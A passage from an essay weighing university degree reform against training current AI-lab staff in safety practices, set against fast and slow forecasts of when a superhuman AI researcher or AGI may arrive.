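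A practitioner who recognises a hazard still needs someone to report it to who can stop the work, and some confidence that the report won't harm her. Bot Mutiny also relays a report that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. The dismissals have no known connection with Robinson's departure. Even a justified dismissal could make colleagues more cautious about raising concerns outside the company. A course can explain how good reporting systems work, but only the employer can set one up.

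### If the most important year is 2027

The value of a slow change depends on how much time there is. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks there may be very little. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

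The group's main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The group calculated that AI is already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in its fastest forecast, the group had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

The group has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the same forecasters, found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the speed in their earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the forecasters' expected dates had hardly changed. The November forecast was a large revision and relied heavily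 on one report.

The LEAP panel gave a much slower forecast in April and May 2026. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives 2050 as the median expert's date for artificial general intelligence, with a 25% chance by 2039, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median superforecaster said 2047. Both groups were forecasting a harder milestone than the superhuman researcher. The system had to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost, and most of the panel had to agree that it existed.

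The panel's forecasts also predate the evidence that changed the AI Futures Project's mind, and the panel has underestimated AI before. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to reach 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed. This is a good reason to expect AGI sooner than 2050, though it doesn't show that 2027 is right.

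### Degree reform or staff training

If the superhuman researcher arrives in 2027, the earlier forecast date, changes to degrees would come too late to reach the people who build it. A student who begins a four-year degree in autumn 2027, when ABET's AI criteria were due to take effect, will graduate in 2031.

Under the slower forecast, degree reform has plenty of time. If the first graduates start work in 2031 and the workforce keeps changing at the rate in the model, about 80% of practitioners will have studied under the new curriculum by 2039, and 98% by 2050. Universities could take a few years to test which courses work before making any of them compulsory.

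Training current staff makes sense under both forecasts because it doesn't have to wait for anyone to graduate. If companies trained half of their practitioners within a year, with the same effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the average would move by 0.10 standard deviations. The elective would move it by 0.035 after ten years.

For 2027, though, what happens at a handful of companies matters most, and many of their staff are already worried. Another lecture on why AI could be dangerous would probably add little at Anthropic, if Coxon is right about what people there understand. More useful training would cover what to do when a test result looks wrong, who can stop a training run, and how to check work that an AI system has done. Staff and their managers could practise this together in drills.

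A superhuman AI researcher would also undermine the workforce model, in which the new curriculum spreads only through hiring, at the rate g + x. If companies replace people who leave with AI systems and create no new jobs for people, that rate falls to zero and the newly trained share stops rising. The beliefs of human researchers would then matter less than those of the people who supervise the systems, run the companies and write the rules, many of whom never took a machine learning course.

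Someone unsure which forecast to trust can support both degree reform and staff training. If she thinks the two forecasts are equally likely, degree reform has about half the expected value it would have if the slower one were certain, and it mainly requires lecturers' time. Staff training is still more urgent, because only it could help in 2027.

The early forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, but the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic have backed slowing down. If they or governments delayed the superhuman researcher until 2035, a degree with its first graduates in 2031 could reach about 55% of the workforce by then.
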